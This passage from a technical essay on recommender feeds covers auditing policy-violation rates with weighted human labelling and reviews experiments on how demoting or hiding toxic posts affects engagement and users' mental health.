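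true rate = (measured rate − f)/(s − f).

The correction requires a precise value of f. If f is about 0.1%, an operator needs about 384,000 human-checked compliant items to estimate it to within 0.01 percentage points, twice as many as the direct audit takes. The error rates must also be measured on items sampled the same way as the feed, because a convenient test set may contain few of the items the ranker promotes. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure but applies the correction once false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured rate.

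### Weighting the sample toward risky items

Dobi and colleagues reduce the number of labels by sampling some items more often than others. Each item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to

impressions × risk score,

with a small amount added to the score so that no item has a zero chance. The estimate then divides each sampled item's impressions by its chance of selection, which removes the bias. Across three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by impressions alone. In a simulation, the confidence interval was 46% narrower, an improvement that would otherwise have taken more than three times as many labels. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy area in typical configurations and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%, relative to the average rate.

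Stronger weighting can make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with tiny chances of selection dominated the estimate.

The misrated items in the invented example cause the same difficulty. An item rated 0.02 is 25 times less likely to be sampled than one rated 0.50 with the same number of impressions, and if it is sampled, it counts 25 times as much. The estimate remains unbiased, but it is noisiest for the errors that the ranker exploits. An operator who suspects such errors should reserve some of the labels for a sample weighted by impressions alone. Labeling more of the items in the top positions would reveal the errors sooner, but the estimate for the whole feed would then have to correct for the extra sampling.

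### Using the audit to correct the feed

An operator can replace the classifier's rate in the multiplier update with the audited rate. Suppose the feed consists of misrated items and λ starts at 2.5. Each round now adds 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47 to λ, but the feed keeps showing the misrated items until λ passes 30, which takes 59 rounds. After that, it shows plain items in most rounds and misrated ones occasionally. The true rate averages the intended 3%, but the average reward is 0.512 instead of 0.55, because the penalty still depends on the faulty ratings and a λ this high removes every edgy item. If the classifier had rated the violating items at 0.01, the same as plain ones, no λ would have enforced the limit.

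Using an upper confidence bound for the cost helps when the classifier is uncertain about an item. In the example, the misrated item loses to plain items at λ = 2.5 if its upper bound is above 0.13, and a new item with little data would have a bound at least that high. But the interval can be narrow even when the classifier is systematically wrong, because it may have been trained on many similar items with the wrong labels. High bounds also demote harmless posts from new creators and harmless posts in languages with few labels.

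Another approach uses human labels to choose the filtering threshold directly. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, apply a technique called conformal risk control to videos that users flag as unwanted. Adapted to a content policy, it would take the recommendations for n users and have people label them. If R(t) is the average share of violating items that remain when the filter has strictness t, the operator picks the least strict filter for which

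(n × R(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ τ.

The expected violation rate for a new user is then at most τ, however inaccurate the classifier is. A poor classifier leads to a stricter filter and a shorter feed, which De Toni and colleagues fill with videos the user has watched before. With τ = 0.0005, the formula requires labelled data from at least 1,999 users, even if none of their recommended items breaks a rule. The guarantee also requires new users and their candidates to resemble those in the labelled data. This condition can fail if a learner keeps changing the feed or creators adapt to it, so the operator would have to repeat the labelling regularly.

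Retraining the classifier on reviewers' labels for items at the top of the feed deals with the cause, but the ranker then promotes items that the classifier still misrates. If retraining corrects nine tenths of the misrated items in the example with 300 candidates, about 10% of requests still include a misrated item, and the true violation rate at the top is 7.5%, which is well below 33% but still more than twice the limit. As in the film recommendation test, the training data should also include randomly chosen items. Each new version of the classifier needs a fresh audit sample, because its accuracy on items it has trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on the items the ranker will promote next.

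## What limits on content have cost in engagement

Even with a perfect classifier, a limit on violations that changes the feed removes items that some users would have engaged with. The loss of engagement can be calculated in the invented example, but it has to be measured on a real platform. The public evidence comes mainly from leaked accounts of Facebook's own tests and from academics who altered people's feeds with browser extensions, without needing the platforms' cooperation. Nearly all of these experiments targeted posts that people find toxic, hostile or harmful, most of which probably break no rule.

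### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

In November 2020, a Facebook team told colleagues on the company's internal network what it had learned from several tests named "P(Bad for the World)", according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) in the New York Times. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large reach were more likely to be rated bad. The team then trained a classifier to predict these ratings and demoted the posts it expected users to call bad.

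The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this number, which the company calls sessions. According to the internal summary, the results were good apart from the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

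In effect, the team could not let engagement fall below a minimum, just as Alibaba's fraud filter could not let sales fall below one, but Facebook's minimum seems to have allowed no visible loss. If a ranker already produces as many sessions as possible, such a minimum rules out any change that would reduce them even slightly. The second version passed either because the News Feed was not fully optimised for sessions or because the loss was too small for the test to detect. The article gives no figures for either version, so the size of the original drop is unknown.

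Several employees told the reporters that they often had to show that a proposed measure against misinformation would not slow growth or anger powerful partisans. One such measure was a classifier for "hate bait", posts that stay within the hate-speech rules but attract a flood of hateful comments. Facebook used it only in groups, not on pages. Two people with knowledge of the discussions said the policy team had found that using it more widely would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

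Facebook disputed this account. Guy Rosen, who oversaw its integrity division, said that demoting pages for hate bait could punish publishers for their followers' comments and would let hostile users reduce a page's reach by spamming it. He denied that politics or lost usage had stopped the project. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said that no News Feed change is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the reporters' sources had no decision-making authority. His statement is consistent with the internal summary, which implies only that time spent was one reason among several.

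A few days after the 2020 US election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight in the News Feed to its internal quality scores for news publishers. Large mainstream outlets became more visible, and partisan pages with high engagement became less visible. The effect on time spent was unclear. Some employees asked to keep the change, but Facebook executive Guy Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

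### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured the loss in engagement without a platform's help. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, who installed a browser extension. They did not tell participants that the study was about toxicity. The extension recorded two weeks of ordinary use. For the next six weeks it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 participants and hid nothing for the other 351.

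A classifier scored each text from 0 to 1, estimating the share of human raters who would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave the discussion. The extension hid every text that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second, and the posts underneath moved up to fill the gap. This is the same as a threshold penalty with an infinite deduction. The extension removed 7% of the items and lowered the average toxicity of what the treated group saw by 73%.

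| Outcome | Change from hiding toxic items |
|---|---|
| Index of engagement on all three platforms | −0.054 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) estimated the lost revenue at about $440 for all users over the six weeks, or roughly 60 cents per person, at 2022 advertising prices. In their abstract, last revised in May 2026, they still report less time spent, fewer advertisements seen and a shift to other sites.

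The control group saw the usual number of posts, so some of the drop could have come from hiding 7% of the feed, regardless of whether those posts were toxic. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people makes it less likely that this explains the whole drop. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, a relative increase of 18%, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. Toxicity itself therefore seems to attract engagement, at least from people curious about the argument in the comments.

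The Twitter figures may also overstate what a filter would do on the ordinary site. To widen the difference between the groups, the extension automatically opened the collapsed replies at the bottom of a conversation, where Twitter places more of the toxic ones. This probably made the control group's Twitter more toxic than usual.

Much of the extra time users spent on other websites went to social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If only one platform sets a strict limit, it may therefore lose users' time to its competitors. If a law imposed the same limit on all platforms, users would have fewer places to find the missing posts, and each platform would probably lose less of their time than the experiment suggests.

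### Reordering feeds for six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer test during and after the 2024 US presidential election. It included 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own order, and an extension gave each of the other participants one of five alternative rankings for up to about five months of the six-month study.

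The ranking closest to a policy penalty promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. It used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, and sorted posts and comments by

score = (constructive qualities) − ½ (manipulative qualities) − ½ (toxicity),

where the constructive qualities include compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the negative ones include insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. Nothing disappeared from the feed, but an item moved by about 30% of the length of the list on average. A second ranking used only the constructive qualities, so a comparison of the two gives some idea of what demoting toxic posts adds.

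The table shows changes in active time, in minutes a day. The last row is a simple average of the five separate estimates.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.302 | +0.151 | −0.191 |
| Promote constructive, demote toxic | −0.366 | +0.477 | −0.221 |
| These two pooled, as published | −0.369 | +0.319 | −0.195 |
| All five pooled, as published | −0.368 | +0.319 | −0.195 |
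| Average of the five estimates | −0.288 | +0.133 | −0.116 |

The paper's headline figures, given for all five rankings, are a loss of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and a gain of 0.32 on X. These figures probably describe only the first two rankings, the Perspective ones, because they match the figures for those two to within 0.001. The paper's pooled counts of likes, shares and other reactions match just as closely. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since one of the other three rankings reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The average effect of all five rankings on X is more likely to be a gain of about 0.13 minutes a day.

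With the ranking that demoted toxic posts, time spent changed by −6.6% on Facebook, +16% on X and −12% on Reddit. The 95% confidence interval for Facebook runs from about −2% to −11%, which includes the 9.2% loss in the earlier experiment. Across the three platforms, Stray and colleagues estimate a change of −0.059 minutes a day, or −0.7%, with an interval from −4% to +2.6%. This combined figure deserves some caution because it does not equal the sum of the separate ones. With another ranking, which inserted posts that challenge political stereotypes, the changes on the three platforms add up to a loss of 0.25 minutes a day, but the combined estimate is a gain of 0.06.

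Promoting constructive posts alone reduced time on Facebook by 0.302 minutes, more than four fifths of the loss with both measures, so most of the loss had little to do with toxicity. Because the score contains no prediction of engagement, the extension replaced the platform's order with its own within the list of posts that the platform supplied. A limit on violations would leave the engagement ranking intact for the great majority of items, so it should reduce engagement less.

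The gain on X is harder to explain. The ranking that also demoted toxic posts had the larger gain there, by about a third of a minute, or about 2.6 standard errors if one treats the two estimates as independent. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may not be getting as much time as it could for a given level of social benefit. In the invented example, a learner that ignores the limit gets the highest possible reward, so any limit that binds must reduce it. A real ranker may be maximising something other than time, or maximising time badly, and then a change can improve both time and social benefit. Such a gain doesn't rule out a loss of time from the limit, because a better ranker might have gained even more time without demoting anything.

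Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found the opposite on Twitter in 2022, when hiding toxic posts reduced engagement. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. One hid posts and the other moved them, one recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements and the other through market research firms, and Twitter's owner and much of its ranking changed in between. Neither result reliably predicts how much engagement X would lose today.

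Stray and colleagues were mainly interested in political hostility, which they measured with an index of two gaps between a person's own party and the other, one in how warmly the person feels toward each party and one in how comfortable they are having friends from each. The five rankings together lowered this index by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth alone narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare that figure with an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, published in 2025, which demoted polarising posts on X for ten days and narrowed the same gap by 2.1 degrees. The ranking that demoted toxic posts was one of two that had a statistically significant effect on polarisation individually. The ranking that only promoted constructive posts had no significant effect, but the difference between its effect and that of demoting toxic posts was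 too small to be sure of.

The random-delivery experiment on an Indian video platform is at the other extreme. Kalra (2025) reports the same results for 8 million users, with exposure to toxic posts falling by 27% and use by 35%. If the 27% refers to the number of toxic posts people saw, the drop in use more than explains it, and toxic posts per unit of use rose by about 12%. Either way, removing personalisation reduced use of the platform by almost four times as large a percentage as hiding toxic posts did on Facebook, and it reduced toxicity much less.

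### Whether users are better off

A drop in engagement hurts the platform, but it doesn't necessarily mean that users are worse off, even though they have chosen to spend less time there. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jimenez Duran and Stalinski, 2024) shows why. If harmful posts make people spend longer on a platform, a company that relies on advertising can profit from showing them even though users would be better off without them. Unless users value the platform for the other people on it, a company that charges a subscription has no such incentive in the model, because harmful posts reduce what people are willing to pay.

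The survey experiment on toxic posts tried to measure this directly by asking how much money people would want for reading more posts of the same kind. It found suggestive evidence that participants wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. They did not want more for a post with profanity than for the clean version, and they found the profane post more entertaining. The classifier labels both kinds toxic, so a filter with a single threshold removes some posts that people enjoy along with some they would rather not see.

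A newer experiment found that less exposure to toxic content can even do harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to hide posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that at least a third of raters would call toxic. After six weeks, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms was 0.15 standard deviations higher in the treated group than in the control group (p = 0.003). The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either of two questionnaires rose by 12 percentage points. The index was still elevated after twelve weeks.

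Half of the control group had posts hidden at random, at about the same rate as in the treated group, and this had no effect on mental health. The effect of hiding toxic posts was slightly larger when measured against these users, at 0.20 standard deviations. The experiment ran once during the 2024 election campaign and once in the summer of 2025, with similar results. Participants who had posts hidden from their feeds were no more likely than others to notice a change, so they probably weren't responding to a belief that their feeds were filtered.

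The damage most likely came through loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The damage was greater for people who got more of their feed from friends and other ordinary accounts than from celebrities and institutions. It was also concentrated among people who mainly used Facebook or X, and was close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. Readers can learn what the people around them are arguing about even from an acquaintance's rude post, so removing such posts makes the feed more polite but leaves readers a little more cut off.

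The result rests on 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, all of them desktop users. Dropping out was unrelated to the treatment, but a finding this surprising needs to be replicated. Stray and colleagues tested a ranking that demoted toxic posts, on a larger sample and over a longer period, and found no effect on well-being (0.003 standard deviations, standard error 0.027). Both results can be right, because users in that study could still find toxic posts further down the feed, and its questionnaire asked about general well-being instead of symptoms. If both are, demotion may be better for users than removal, at least for posts that break no rule.

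Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues value the harm in their mental-health experiment at about $158 per treated participant. That is more than two hundred times the advertising revenue lost per person in the 2022 experiment, so if the finding holds up, the platform's lost revenue is a minor part of the total cost. They do not conclude that moderation is a mistake, because their experiment measured only the people whose feeds it changed, and hateful posts also harm their targets and have been linked to violence against minorities. They suggest putting a warning on toxic posts instead of hiding them, and treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers. A personalised penalty could treat friends' posts more leniently, but a limit on violations that applies equally to everyone could not.

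### From toxic posts to rule-breaking ones

A content policy usually forbids far less than these experiments removed. The first extension hid one item in fourteen. If 0.05% of impressions violate the policy, the rate used in the audit example, a perfect filter would remove one in 2,000, which is 140 times fewer. If the loss were proportional to the number of items removed, the 9.2% loss on Facebook would shrink to about 0.07%. Violating items may well be more engaging than merely rude ones, but even if removing each one lost ten times as much engagement, the total loss would be only about 0.7%.

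This rough calculation applies to an average user of a platform that already polices its feed. All the experiments started from feeds where the platform was already removing and demoting content, so they measured the engagement lost by going further. The loss from the existing rules is separate, and it can be far larger for a feed that has drifted. In the invented example, moving from the drifted feed to the 3% limit reduces the reward by 31%. The demotion failure that ended in 2022 accidentally tested the effect of existing rules, but Facebook did not report in its brief statement how engagement had changed.

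A classifier's mistakes may reduce engagement more than removing actual violations does. Suppose a filter catches every violation but also removes 1% of compliant items. It then removes 21 items for every one it was meant to remove, and most of the lost engagement comes from posts that broke no rule. An experiment with a real classifier measures the combined loss from mistakes and correct removals. An operator deciding whether a limit reduces engagement too much should therefore look first at how much of the loss a better classifier would recover.

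People outside the platforms could hardly detect a loss as small as 0.07%. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an effect 140 times smaller with the same design takes about 20,000 (140²) times as many people. An experiment of 742 users would have to grow to nearly 15 million, and only a platform could run one that large.

Browser extensions do not work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. Participants in the 2022 experiment estimated that they did a little over half of their Facebook browsing on a computer, and the later experiment required participants to do at least 30% of their social media use on one. People might have made up for the missing posts on their phones, which would make the measured loss too large. This did not seem to happen, at least on Twitter, where treated users also posted less from the mobile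 app.

Creators also don't know when a browser extension hides their toxic posts, and losing a few hundred viewers gives them no reason to change what they write. A platform-wide filter would give them a reason, because it would reduce their reach across the whole platform. Ordinary users might respond too. In the 2022 experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Applying the filter to everyone would therefore reduce toxicity by more than the filter alone removes. The effect on engagement is uncertain. Creators might learn to hold people's attention within the rules, which would reduce the loss of engagement, or some might take their audience elsewhere.

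Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. A six-week experiment is too short to capture that adjustment, but theirs was probably long enough. The early loss in engagement could grow as people who came for the arguments leave, or it could reverse if a calmer feed keeps people who would otherwise have left. Raters call a post toxic partly because it might make someone leave a discussion, so a short test may capture the curiosity such posts arouse but miss the users they eventually drive away.

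### What a cost curve would require

None of these experiments measured engagement under several limits on policy violations. Facebook's two versions of the "bad for the world" demotion come closest, but the second changed both the strength of the demotion and the number of posts it applied to, and the two results cannot be plotted on a curve without figures.

A platform could obtain the curve by giving random groups of users different limits, say 0.03%, 0.05% and 0.07%, and training a separate learner for each group. Dividing the difference in engagement between two neighbouring groups by the difference in their violation rates gives an estimate of λ, the engagement lost per unit of tightening in the limit. The platform would have to measure the violation rates through audits, because a learner may meet its limit by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

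The audits would be the expensive part. With about 192,000 labelled impressions per group, the platform would know each group's violation rate to within roughly 0.01 percentage points, and the gap of 0.02 points between neighbouring groups would have a margin of error of about 0.014. The estimate of engagement lost per point of reduction in the violation rate could be too low by two fifths or too high by a factor of three, even if the platform measured engagement perfectly. Setting the limits further apart would make the estimate more precise, but the group with the loosest limit would have to see more violating content than the platform normally allows.
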